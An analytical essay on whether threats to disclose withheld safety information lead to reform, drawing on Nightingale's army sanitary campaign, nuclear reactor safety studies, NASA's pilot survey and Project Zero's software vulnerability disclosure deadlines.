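Panmure agreed to a Royal Commission in October 1856, before any threat that Cook records. The royal family's support probably helped persuade him. The Queen had asked Nightingale to stay in Scotland and meet him there with her backing. Even Strachey, who emphasizes the threat, writes that the support of the Queen, the Cabinet and public opinion made the Commission impossible to resist. Still, royal approval did not end the delay. Prince Albert had complained to Lefroy that officials ignored him on military education, and Nightingale wrote after her meetings that the royal couple's will was satisfactory but their power was not.

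Public anger is a stronger rival explanation. In January 1856 the government issued a report by McNeill and Colonel Tulloch that blamed particular officers for the failure of supplies in the Crimea. A board of other officers cleared them all and blamed the Treasury for failing to send some pressed hay. The *Times* attacked the board, and several cities sent McNeill and Tulloch formal addresses of support. Panmure responded by offering each man £1,000, which both refused. On 12 March 1857 Herbert asked the House of Commons to call for a proper honour for them, and the Prime Minister, Lord Palmerston, gave way without a vote. Tulloch received the knighthood that Nightingale had requested for him the previous November and Panmure had refused.

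The royal warrant for the Commission followed less than eight weeks later. Panmure had just watched the press and Parliament force his government to retreat over the Crimea, which would have made any public appeal by Nightingale look more dangerous. But that experience could also have moved him to act even if she had never considered an appeal, and the sequence of events doesn't show which explanation is right.

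Herbert had some leverage of his own, because replacing a respected former minister who had resigned in protest would have been awkward. He had set conditions for taking the chair, including the appointment of an army doctor whom Panmure did not want to recall from Canada. Panmure gave in on the doctor.

The quarrel over Netley, a large military hospital then under construction near Southampton, shows the limits of this pressure. Nightingale thought the design unhealthy and wanted separate pavilions. She persuaded Palmerston, who told Panmure in January 1857 that it would be better to pull down what was already there and start again. Panmure answered that this would break the building contracts and reflect badly on everyone who had planned the hospital. The War Office put the cost at £70,000. Nightingale lost, but she got more windows and better ventilation. Panmure granted the cheap demands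 and resisted the expensive one, as the bargaining models predict. However, there is no sign that Nightingale ever threatened to publish over Netley.

### A threat that did reach Panmure

Better evidence of pressure through disclosure comes from August 1857, when it was Herbert who applied the pressure. The Commission had finished its work in three months. It confirmed that soldiers at home died at twice the civilian rate, and in some places the gap was much wider. In the Knightsbridge barracks, the death rate was more than five times that of civilians in the surrounding parish of Kensington.

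Herbert told Panmure privately what the report would contain and warned that it was "likely to arrest a good deal of general attention." He said there was still time to begin reforms before the public saw it. If the government issued its new orders together with the report, it would get credit for acting promptly. Herbert proposed four sub-commissions, which he would chair, to carry out the recommendations. They would repair the barracks, set up a statistical department, found an army medical school and reorganize the Army Medical Department.

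Herbert's message was very polite, but it had most of the features of a disclosure deadline. Herbert could delay publication for a while but not prevent it. Panmure could still change how bad the government would look when it happened, and this would take him little effort because Herbert was offering to do most of the work. We know Panmure received the message because he wrote back.

Panmure agreed in general terms on 14 August, then returned to grouse shooting in Scotland. He later withdrew his consent to the sub-commission on the Medical Department, but restored it under pressure. Nightingale complained in October that he had "not done a thing." By mid-November he had granted the last of the four sub-commissions, shortly before Parliament was due to meet in December. The Commission's report came out early in 1858, when the sub-commissions were already at work. Cook links the late publication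 to these negotiations, which suggests that Herbert's offer to delay it was genuine.

### The inquiry, the reforms and the deaths

Nightingale's threat can plausibly explain only part of the first outcome, the appointment of an inquiry, because Panmure had already accepted the idea. Fear of what she might publish could have helped to end the delay, or to keep the inquiry broad when officials wanted it narrow. It is impossible to tell how much it helped from Panmure's case alone, because the Queen, the Prime Minister, the Commons and the *Times* all pressed him within a few months. A comparison with a second minister who faced the same pressures, but no threat from Nightingale, would be better evidence than more of her letters. She was also a very unusual person to hold damaging information. An army doctor with the same figures and no popular following might have lost his post, and his letters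 might not have survived.

Herbert had more to do with the adoption of the recommendations. The prospect of publication got the four sub-commissions started in 1857, but Panmure left office when Palmerston's government fell in February 1858. His successor, General Peel, chose a reformer to replace Smith, but according to Cook the permanent officials were as obstructive as before. Once the Commission's report was public, Nightingale sent a pamphlet of her mortality diagrams to ministers, members of Parliament and army commanders. In May 1858 the Commons resolved that improvements were "imperatively called for". These were effects of publication itself, rather than the threat of it, aided by considerable lobbying.

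Herbert became Secretary of State for War in June 1859, and most of the reforms came in the next two years. The army improved the ventilation, heating and water supply of its barracks and opened the medical school. Threats were no longer needed, because the minister had written the recommendations himself. He died in August 1861.

Strachey claims that mortality in the army had halved by 1861 "since the days of the Crimea". It isn't clear what he is comparing, and wartime would be a poor baseline, because the death rate in the war hospitals had fallen to about the peacetime level before the war ended. Nightingale made a better comparison in her tribute to Herbert, *Army sanitary administration and its reform under the late Lord Herbert*. Her charts, as McDonald describes them, compare army deaths in 1837–46 with those in 1859–61 and show a dramatic fall. McDonald attributes the fall to changes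 in hospitals and barracks, and this is quite likely at least partly right. But the earlier period ends thirteen years before the later one begins, so some of the fall may have come before Herbert took office, or even before Nightingale wrote her letter.

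## Safety information withheld by governments

Florence Nightingale had her own copy of the figures she threatened to publish. Outsiders who want safety information from a government usually have no copy, so they have to get it released before they can use it to press for anything else. This makes it easy to confuse a demand for publication with a demand for reform, but a government can publish the information without changing its practice.

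### The accident study that stayed in draft

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. In 1957 it published WASH-740, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of the worst accident a reactor might have. WASH-740 found that such an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The AEC considered the accident extremely unlikely but had only a poll of experts to support this. According to Time magazine, this scenario probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument.

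The nuclear industry needed the study too. It helped to justify the Price-Anderson Act, which promised government money for accident victims beyond what private insurers would cover. The act was due to expire in 1967. At a hearing in 1964, Chet Holifield, a leading member of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, asked almost in passing whether the AEC would update the study before it requested an extension. Commissioner James Ramey said yes. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) draws on the AEC's internal records to show how much trouble that answer caused over the next year.

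Brookhaven's new damage estimates were much higher than the earlier ones, mainly because reactors had become larger. Some AEC officials had expected them to be lower. The worst case assumed that the core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor melted, the safety systems failed, and the containment building had a large hole in it. Radioactivity could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania. One estimate put the deaths at 45,000, and Brookhaven soon decided to leave casualties out of the report.

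The AEC hoped that a low probability would make these figures less frightening. It hired the Planning Research Corporation, which had data from 1,500 reactor-years of operation. The firm was 95% certain that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than one in 500 per reactor-year. This is roughly the limit one would calculate from 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe, because if the true chance were one in 500, the probability of having none would be (499/500)^1500, or about 5%. The figure therefore reflected the lack of operating experience more than the danger of reactors. It was still useless for reassurance. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) points out that at that rate a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgment, was extremely low. Even its most pessimistic figure implied that a reactor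 running since the age of the dinosaurs would have had about one accident.

Clifford Beck, the official in charge of the update, suggested publishing a short summary without numbers and releasing the details months later. He also showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, which urged him to keep the results from the public. John Palfrey was the only commissioner who argued for publication. He told his colleagues in March 1965 that they were treating the risk as small enough to impose on cities but too large for reactor manufacturers to bear, and that hiding the study would make this look worse.

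In June the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter instead. He wrote that the consequences of an accident could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study but gave no figures. Holifield had already approved a draft. Ramey telephoned the editors of *Nucleonics*, a trade journal whose reporters had learned of the study, and persuaded them not to write about it.

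David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, had learned of the update from a speech by Palfrey. When he asked for a copy, Palfrey answered that "no new report is in existence or contemplated." This was true only in that nobody had finished the drafts. In *The Nation* that October, Pesonen accused the AEC of suppression, and the AEC repeated Palfrey's answer to anyone who asked.

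Bargaining models suggest that someone who holds evidence can gain something by revealing only that it exists. Pesonen revealed that the study existed but had no page of it to show, so the AEC could deny there was anything to release, and he had nothing worse to publish later.

The AEC was more worried about the coal industry, which had been attacking nuclear power for years. In the spring of 1965 the two sides reached an unwritten understanding that the AEC would stop criticizing coal plants for air pollution and the coal lobby would stop criticizing reactors on safety. At the June hearings on Price-Anderson, coal representatives mentioned the update once, in passing. Walker can't tell whether the AEC made the arrangement with the update in mind, but it did remove the opponent most likely to ask about it. The simple bargaining model leaves out the possibility that a target will offer something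 other than reform in exchange for silence, as both sides did here by each agreeing to keep quiet about a danger to the public.

### Getting documents out of the AEC

The Freedom of Information Act, which took effect in 1967, gave people like Pesonen a way to go to court. David Comey of Businessmen for the Public Interest, a Chicago group, used it in 1972 to ask for records on nuclear plants around Lake Michigan. An AEC lawyer, Rowden (1972), offered him 62 pages of staff reports on the Kewaunee plant for $6.20 and some 470 pages of meeting agendas for about $130, plus copying. But he refused to release the minutes of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who reviewed every reactor, because the law exempted internal deliberations.

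Comey and others sued. The appeals court's order, printed in Environmental Law Reporter's *Comey v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), concerns those minutes and does not mention WASH-740. By then the AEC had handed over most of what the plaintiffs wanted without a ruling. The trial judge privately read 40 pages of minutes on three plants and ordered the release of four passages, including a single sentence and a three-digit number. In July 1973 the appeals court upheld the release of two passages and reversed the release of another. It did not need to decide on the number, which had been accidentally revealed in court. The more important part of the order concerned 9,000 pages of minutes on other reactors. The court rejected the AEC's argument that a sworn statement from the committee's secretary was enough to keep them all secret.

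Other groups were suing as well. An Indiana conservation group had begun *Porter County Chap., Etc. v. United States Atom. En. Com'n* in October 1972, with Sharp (1974) as the judge.

The AEC released the WASH-740 update in 1973 without a court judgment. According to Wellock, Myron Cherry, who was also one of Comey's lawyers, threatened to sue for it, and the AEC's leaders decided they had no choice but to release it. WISE International, an antinuclear organization, credits a records request by the Union of Concerned Scientists. Both accounts could be true, since a threat to sue often follows a request, but they don't establish whose action led to the release.

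This is a fairly clear example of a successful threat to force disclosure. The AEC had turned down earlier requests, including one from US senator Mike Gravel, when refusing carried little risk. By the spring of 1973, a judge had already read some of its minutes and ordered parts of them released. The AEC could reasonably expect to lose, and if the update was going to come out anyway, it was better off choosing when. However, Cherry demanded the document itself and did not offer to leave it secret if the AEC made reactors safer.

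Once the file was open, it was easy to get more documents from it. In June 1980, Grossman, an editor on Long Island, requested one letter from the update by its document number and enclosed a dime for copying (Grossman, 1980).

### What changed in reactor regulation

Reactor rules did change while the update was secret, but for other reasons. In 1966 experts reviewing two large reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, realized that a melted core might break through the containment building. The AEC rewrote its general design criteria the next year. The draft grew from about two dozen criteria to 70 and required much more backup for cooling and power systems, but it weakened the requirement that containment hold even if emergency cooling failed completely. Wellock traces these changes to arguments among the AEC, its advisers and the manufacturers, with very little influence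 from the public.

The update affected regulation less directly. When the AEC refused Gravel's request, it promised him a new study that would estimate probabilities as well as consequences. It assigned a few people and about $200,000 to the work, but they made no progress. Then in 1971 a court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews, and the new Environmental Protection Agency began asking why the AEC considered the worst accidents too unlikely to analyse. The Joint Committee also wanted a study. In March 1972 the AEC turned to Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT.

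Rasmussen planned to use fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if there is a one in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables both, the fire is ten times as likely to stop them as their own faults are. An analyst who leaves the fire out of the tree will greatly underestimate the chance of losing both pumps.

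For a year Ramey resisted letting Rasmussen estimate how many people an accident might kill. Cherry's threat undercut his position, because a figure of 45,000 deaths was about to reach the newspapers whatever the new study covered. The commissioners approved the full study at the end of May 1973. Wellock, who had a staff member's notebook from these meetings, thinks the coming release made Rasmussen's work look more like a solution than a problem. But Rasmussen had also just given the commissioners a rough estimate that the worst accident would kill 1,400 people immediately and occur once in 10 billion years. That estimate might have persuaded Ramey without any lawsuit.

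None of this was meant to reform safety practice. The AEC's general manager hoped the new study would "bury" WASH-740, and at a hearing that September Rasmussen called the old worst-case calculations far from reality. But the draft he and his colleagues published in August 1974 put the chance of a serious accident at one in 17,000, when many experts had assumed one in a million. The main contributors to the risk were small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once, not the dramatic pipe break that the AEC's rules focused on.

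Critics found serious flaws in the study, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, partly rejected it in 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that year involved several of the weaknesses the study had identified. The threat had helped to produce these findings, but the NRC started to use them in regulation only after the accident.

Congress had also abolished the AEC in 1974 and separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, arguably a bigger reform than any single rule. The release of the update can't have helped the agency, but in 1972 members of the Joint Committee were already talking about breaking it up, after opponents accused it of stifling a witness from its own staff.

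Walker and Wellock wrote as historians employed by the NRC. Ford, in *The cult of the atom*, drew on hundreds of records requests that he and his colleagues at the Union of Concerned Scientists had filed. He is much harsher, accusing senior officials of pressuring their own experts to keep quiet. All three agree that the AEC hid the update. Walker doubts that this deprived scientists of much, since the main finding was that a bigger reactor could have a bigger accident. He is probably right about scientists, but the people Palfrey was worried about, those living near a proposed reactor, had no such expertise.

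### The RBMK reactors

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a type of large Soviet power reactor. Soviet nuclear power stations had had at least 13 serious accidents before then. Part of an RBMK core melted near Leningrad in 1975, and fuel ruptured in another reactor at Chernobyl in 1982. The authorities treated such events as state secrets and often kept them even from the managers and operators of similar plants.

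The designers of the RBMK reactor were slow to correct a known defect in its control rods. An operator lowers these rods into the core to absorb neutrons and stop the reaction. An RBMK rod had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When the rod started down from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs neutrons and graphite mostly doesn't, so the power there could rise for a few seconds. Engineers observed the effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The designers knew about it, but they had not modified the rods by the time the operators at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button.

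Valery Legasov, a chemist and deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, presented the Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident to foreign experts in Vienna in August 1986. He put most of the blame on the operators, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers largely accepted this in their first report. In 1992 they revised the report and gave much more weight to the reactor's design, but they still criticized the operators, who had gone ahead with a test at 200 megawatts when the plan called for 700.

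In the popular version of these events, a threat to tell the truth forced the Soviet government to fix its reactors. In the 2019 television series *Chernobyl*, Legasov misleads the Vienna meeting as part of a deal to get the reactors repaired, then reveals the flaw in court when the repairs aren't made. According to the closing captions, his suicide and the tapes he left made the problem impossible to ignore.

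No such threat is documented. The real Legasov did not testify at the 1987 trial, and he died in April 1988. The dates don't fit either, because the Soviet delegation had already described some changes in Vienna, such as resetting the control rods so that none could leave the core completely. Over the next few years the plants added fixed absorbers, raised fuel enrichment, replaced the control rods and installed a faster shutdown system.

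The accident itself is enough to explain these changes. The government had other RBMKs running and could neither risk losing another nor close them all. Officials repaired the reactors while still giving a misleading account of why they needed repair. Before 1986, anyone in the Soviet Union who threatened to publish would have risked prison and had no free press to publish in. Nobody was in a position to make a credible threat, so the case doesn't show that one would have failed.

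### NASA's survey of pilots

Between 2001 and 2004, interviewers working for NASA telephoned about 24,000 pilots and asked how often they had experienced events such as near collisions, bird strikes and interference on runways. A survey of randomly chosen pilots may be able to measure how common such events are, which voluntary confidential reports can't do because nobody knows how many pilots stay silent.

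The Associated Press spent more than a year trying to get the results of NASA's survey. NASA refused, and a senior official explained in writing that the results might damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. In October 2007 the AP ran a story about the refusal. It cited a person familiar with the survey, who said that some dangerous events seemed at least twice as common as other government monitoring suggested.

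Congress reacted within days. NASA had told its contractor to return the data and delete its own copies, and a House committee moved to stop this. At a hearing on 31 October, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, promised to release what he could by the end of the year. On 31 December the agency published more than 16,000 pages of responses, after removing details that might have identified pilots or airlines. The format made the data very difficult to analyse.

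The story succeeded where Pesonen's article had failed partly because the reporters had NASA's refusal in writing, and its stated reason was embarrassing. Congress's response probably mattered more. Holifield had approved the AEC's uninformative letter before it was sent, while the House committee in 2007 sided with the reporters. NASA gave way only after its refusal became public, so it was responding to publicity about its secrecy. If the reporters' earlier questions amounted to a threat to run the story, that threat had not been enough.

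There is little sign that flying became safer as a result. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the survey in 2009. It considered the design appropriate but warned that sampling and other problems made the answers hard to interpret. NASA did not resume the interviews.

### What legislators can withhold in return

Members of Congress have some leverage that reporters lack. Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate's intelligence committee in 1976, contains a procedure for publishing classified information against the wishes of the executive branch. If the committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest, it notifies the president. It can publish after five days unless the president personally objects in writing and certifies that the harm to the national interest would outweigh the public interest. If the president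 objects, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate for a vote.

This procedure is a weak threat in practice, though it resembles a disclosure deadline in giving a president five days after notice to release the information in a form of his choosing. Carrying it out requires a majority of a committee that depends on the intelligence agencies' cooperation, and then possibly a majority of the Senate. There is no public record of the Senate using the procedure to overrule a president. A senator who skips the procedure and publishes alone risks an ethics investigation and even expulsion.

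Legislators can also hold back something the executive branch wants. In 1974 Congress passed a bill extending the Price-Anderson Act, but the extension would not take effect until the Joint Committee had reviewed and reported on Rasmussen's study. A memo to President Ford in the Ford Library's *Enrolled Bill H. R. 15323 Price-Anderson Act Amendments* (1974) found most of the bill acceptable but called this condition a "unique and serious constitutional issue". Ford vetoed the bill.

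In April 2025, Senator Ron Wyden placed a hold on Sean Plankey, the president's nominee to run the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and said he would lift it when the agency published a report on security weaknesses in the telephone system. CISA had commissioned the report in 2022 but would not publish it, although it was unclassified and Wyden's staff had read it. A hold is a senator's notice that he will refuse the unanimous consent that lets the Senate confirm nominees quickly. It can delay a nominee but can't defeat one whom the majority is determined to confirm.

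In July CISA said it would release the report, and the Senate unanimously passed a bill by Wyden requiring the release, but the House did not pass it. That autumn the Senate's majority changed the rules to let it confirm nominees in batches, which weakened holds like Wyden's. Plankey still didn't get a vote, reportedly because a Republican senator objected to him over an unrelated shipbuilding contract. The Senate returned his nomination in January 2026 with the report still unpublished, and the president nominated him again that month.

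Wyden demanded that CISA publish the report. He clearly wanted phone companies to improve their security, and he argued that the report would help, but CISA could have met his demand without any company changing anything. He threatened to withhold a nominee's confirmation, not to disclose information.

### Where practice changed

| | AEC accident study | RBMK reactors | NASA survey | Telecom report |
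|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Worst-case estimates | Earlier accidents and a rod defect | Pilots' answers | Findings on phone security |
| Who could release it | AEC, Brookhaven | Soviet officials and scientists | NASA, its contractor | CISA |
| Demand | The document | None documented | The data | The report |
| What came first | Threat of a lawsuit | Accident | News story about the refusal | Hold on a nominee |
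| Documents | Released after eight years | Fuller account by 1992 | Partly released | Unpublished in January 2026 |
| Safety practice | Changed after a later accident | Changed after the accident | No clear change | No clear change |

In both nuclear cases, reforms followed an accident, while the other two cases led at most to the release of documents. The cases also differ in whether the body withholding the information had authority over the operations concerned, so accidents may not be the only explanation. The AEC, its successor and the Soviet government had authority over the reactors. NASA does not run airlines and CISA does not run telephone networks, so both agencies were withholding information about the safety of other organizations' operations. Someone who wanted safer flights would have had to put pressure on the airlines or on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates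 them, and could have used NASA's data only as a means of doing so.

The documents also differed in how useful they were for deciding what to fix. An estimate of 45,000 deaths is a reason to worry about reactors, but an engineer can't use it to decide which part to replace. The RBMK's defects had specific remedies, as did many of the weaknesses identified in Rasmussen's study. If someone had held a list of such defects in 1965 and offered the AEC silence in return for repairs, the case would have been a real test of threatened disclosure.

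## Publication deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers often have evidence of a specific defect that an engineer could repair in weeks, which nobody had in 1965. Many tell the vendor when they will publish it. They have done this thousands of times, and Google's team keeps public records that include the cases where the vendor gave in. These records avoid much of the bias that arises elsewhere because successful threats stay hidden, but they can't show what vendors would have done without a deadline.

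### From mailing lists to 90 days

In the 1990s, researchers who thought vendors were ignoring them posted flaws to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. Google (2010) defines this practice, called full disclosure, as giving everyone the complete details at the same time. Its defenders argue that users need to know about a flaw immediately because attackers may already be using it, and that publicity makes vendors act faster. Under the rival practice, responsible disclosure, the researcher gives the vendor a chance to release a patch first. Google saw no particular consensus on which practice is safer for users.

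Unlike immediate full disclosure, a publication deadline gives the vendor time to fix a flaw first, and it applies pressure that waiting indefinitely for a patch does not. In October 2000, CERT/CC, the centre that coordinates reports of flaws, announced that it would normally publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them on to vendors, generally allowed 120 days, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022).

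In 2014, Google founded Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software. The team settled on giving vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date (Project Zero, 2019). Many flaws took more than six months to fix, and some were never fixed.

From 2021 until November 2026 the procedure worked like this:

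1. A researcher sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw and a notice that it will become public in 90 days.
2. If the vendor releases a patch in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install it. In the examples given in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 to publication on day 113.
3. A vendor that commits to a patch by day 104 can get a grace period, but publication still comes by day 120.
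4. Without a patch or such a commitment, Project Zero publishes on day 90.
5. If the vendor says it won't fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes without waiting for the deadline.

Under these rules, a vendor that complies gets a delay, so the flaw is already fixed when Project Zero publishes it, but the vendor can't keep the flaw secret permanently. This modest assurance is easy to believe because Project Zero never has to promise indefinite secrecy. It also avoids the worst feature of the chemical engineer's bargain, in which the workers might never learn about the old valve.

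The threat is also credible. Up to July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 flaws for which users had no patch, and it reports that Google extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One extension, to 216 days, covered Spectre and Meltdown, a family of processor flaws. Project Zero has otherwise preferred to change the rules for everyone. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* mentions a 2015 dispute between Google and Microsoft over a flaw that Google had published on schedule. Project Zero introduced the grace period in February 2015, after cases such as one where a vendor's monthly update was due two days after the deadline. Willis (2020), writing for the team, ruled out grace for any flaw that would take longer than 104 days to fix.

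### What publication does to vendors

The best-known estimate comes from Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They followed 420 flaws from 2000 to 2003. Because one flaw can affect several vendors' products, this gave them 1,429 flaw-vendor pairs.

They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it hasn't already done so. This chance was nearly two and a half times as high once the flaw was public. An earlier version of the work, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), put the increase at 137%. For example, a vendor with a 1% daily chance of patching a secret flaw would patch 26% of such flaws within 30 days. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.4%, it would patch 52%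 in that time.

The 2010 paper estimates that publishing a flaw immediately brings the patch forward by about 35 days (the earlier version had 29). The paper says this is the effect of disclosure itself, not the threat of it. Many vendors in the study knew about CERT's 45-day deadline while their flaws were still secret, so the estimate largely compares vendors expecting publication with vendors whose flaws were already public. It leaves out any speedup caused by the expectation.

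Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT had not handled. The 2006 version suggests that CERT had better lines of communication with vendors and that they valued its analysis. The threat of publication at CERT's deadline could also have contributed, but the figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

Severity also complicates the comparison because security researchers decide which flaws to publish. If they report the most dangerous flaws privately and post the minor ones, vendors will hurry to fix the private flaws because they are dangerous, and publication will look less effective than it is. Publication could also look more effective than it is if flaws become public because attackers are already using them, since vendors would have hurried anyway. In the study, which controlled for severity, vendors patched severe flaws faster, but a severity score leaves out much of what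 a vendor knows about its own product.

In Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), Derek Jones reanalysed data that the researchers had released. His result appears to support them only because he misread its sign. He used a Cox model, in which each factor multiplies the daily chance of a patch by e raised to the power of its coefficient. After averaging over severity and year, he got a coefficient of 0.3 for flaws known only to the vendor. Since e^0.3 is about 1.35, he concluded that private flaws take 35% longer to patch. But a positive coefficient raises the daily chance of a patch, so his result means that vendors patched private flaws sooner. In his graph of the raw data, public flaws also went unpatched for longer.

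In the same output, being private multiplied the daily chance of a patch for a flaw of average severity by about 2.8 in 2001, 1.4 in 2002 and 0.7 in 2003. Only the 2003 figure agrees with the published study.

This refutation is weak. Jones describes the model's fit as very poor. His sample contains 2,081 patches, more than the 1,429 pairs in the main study, so he evidently used different records, which he says came from the US National Vulnerability Database. A public database can list a private flaw only after somebody reveals it, often together with a patch. Flaws that vendors quietly left unpatched are probably missing, which would make vendors appear to patch secret flaws faster than they do.

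### Project Zero's record

As of 29 July 2025, Project Zero counted 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them within the deadline or a grace period. Of the 1,927 flaws since grace periods began in February 2015, vendors fixed 96.9% in time, 1,629 within 90 days and 238 during the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch.

Subtracting the later flaws from the total leaves 204 from the team's first months. The team published 35 of these (17%) without a patch, compared with 3% of the 1,927 later flaws. Vendors still needed more than 90 days for 298 of the later flaws (15%), so nearly all of the improvement came from giving them two more weeks.

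Ryan Schoen, also of Project Zero, published more detailed figures for 2019 to 2021. The team reported 376 flaws. Vendors fixed 351 (93.4%), declined to fix 14 and had yet to fix 11. The 93.4% includes late fixes. Of the 346 fixed flaws in his breakdown, vendors fixed 294 by day 90, 34 during the grace period and 18 later.

The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. If each vendor's share of the reports had stayed at its 2019 level, about two-thirds of the total fall would have come from a miscellaneous group of smaller vendors, whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. Schoen concedes this may reflect a change in which products the team studied.

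The size of the deadline's effect depends on how many of the 376 flaws vendors would have fixed anyway, which these figures don't show. The deadline added about three percentage points if vendors would have fixed 90% without it, and 43 points if they would have fixed half. The average fix times suggest that the effect varied by vendor. Developers of the Linux kernel took 25 days on average, so a 90-day limit probably made little difference to them. Microsoft took 83 days and used the grace period for 15 of its 80 flaws, so it was clearly working close to the limit, although Schoen suspects that its monthly update schedule was part of the reason.

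Project Zero also reports, without naming either vendor, that one responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy. Without figures for vendors that faced no deadline in those years, it is hard to say how much of the change would have happened anyway.

A control group would consist of similar flaws reported to the same vendors without a deadline. The AI company OpenAI was making such reports when it published *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). Its policy left the timetable open by default but reserved the right to publish. Comparing patching times for its reports with those for Project Zero's would be worthwhile, but it could exaggerate the benefit of deadlines, because Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that have no deadline. If a vendor moves an engineer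 from an OpenAI report to a Project Zero report, the difference in patching times includes both the time saved on Project Zero's report and the delay to OpenAI's.

A patch can also meet a deadline without fixing the flaw. In 2022 the Zero Day Initiative complained about "placebo" patches and introduced shorter deadlines for flaws that remained after a failed fix: 30 days for critical ones that it expected attackers to exploit, and 60 or 90 for the rest. Schelling's advice to demand visible deeds doesn't entirely solve this problem, because a patch's quality is harder to see than its release.

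### Naming the vendor in the first week

On 29 July 2025 Project Zero began a trial called Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but withholds all technical details. Tim Willis, who announced the trial, presented it mainly as a way to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products. A phone maker, for example, might learn that its chip supplier has a fix coming and ask for it.

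The result is close to a pure public threat, because everyone can see who must act and by when, but the damaging information is still secret. Project Zero would also find it more awkward to back down, because outsiders can check whether it published on time. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on vendors but worried that a notice that didn't indicate severity could cause unnecessary panic.

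Project Zero tracks the outcomes of flaws it reported in 2025 and 2026 on separate pages. The table below covers the 2025 reports in the trial as of 17 March 2026, and the 2026 reports whose 90 days had run out by 3 November. It omits newer reports because vendors have already closed the easy ones while the hard ones are still open.

| Outcome | 2025 reports | 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Closed by day 30 | 3 | 15 |
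| Closed on days 31–60 | 7 | 6 |
| Closed on days 61–90 | 15 | 16 |
| Closed on days 91–104 | 8 | 3 |
| Closed after day 104 | 4 | 0 |
| Still unfixed | 1 | 6 |
| No fix date applicable | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 46 |

("Closed" generally means fixed, but it can include flaws that the vendor declined to fix. The 2025 column leaves out a duplicate entry and corrects one fix time from 98 days to 90, to match its dates.)

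Of the reports with a definite outcome, vendors closed 66% of those from 2025 and 80% of those from 2026 within 90 days. The figure for February 2015 to July 2025 was 85%. There is therefore no sign that naming vendors early made them faster, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't, because the products were different. The 2025 list has many Windows flaws, while many of the quick fixes in 2026 came from open-source projects such as Linux and FreeType. The trial also began for every vendor at once, which left no comparison group. Even a perfect comparison with earlier years would measure only the effect of announcing the threat publicly, since vendors already faced the same deadline in private.

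Half of the 62 on-time closures came in the 30 days before the deadline. Bargaining models predict this sort of bunching, but monthly update schedules would produce some of it too.

Schneier also objected that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when its team reduces confidence in competitors' products. The trackers do include flaws in Google's own products. Eleven flaws were still unfixed or took more than 104 days to fix, and nine of those were in Google products, mostly Pixel phones. Perhaps Google fears exposure by its own employees less than other companies do, or perhaps flaws in phone components take a long time to fix.

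Closing a report also doesn't mean anyone is safer yet. By 3 November, vendors had closed 57 reports on Project Zero's 2026 tracker, some of them recent. For 46 of the 57, Project Zero lists the date when a user's device was first protected as "Unknown".

### Users without a patch

A missed deadline leaves the vendor's users exposed to attack, though they had no part in the bargain. This risk makes the threat different from a threat to publish an embarrassing memo, and it gives vendors a respectable reason to ask for more time.

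Project Zero has argued that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws has a neutral short-term effect on attackers. An attacker usually needs several flaws to break into a device, and Project Zero typically publishes only one of them. Turning that flaw into a working attack takes considerable skill, and anyone with that skill could probably find another way in. A patch also usually arrives soon after the missed deadline. Project Zero weighs this small risk against the long-term benefit of faster patches for everyone.

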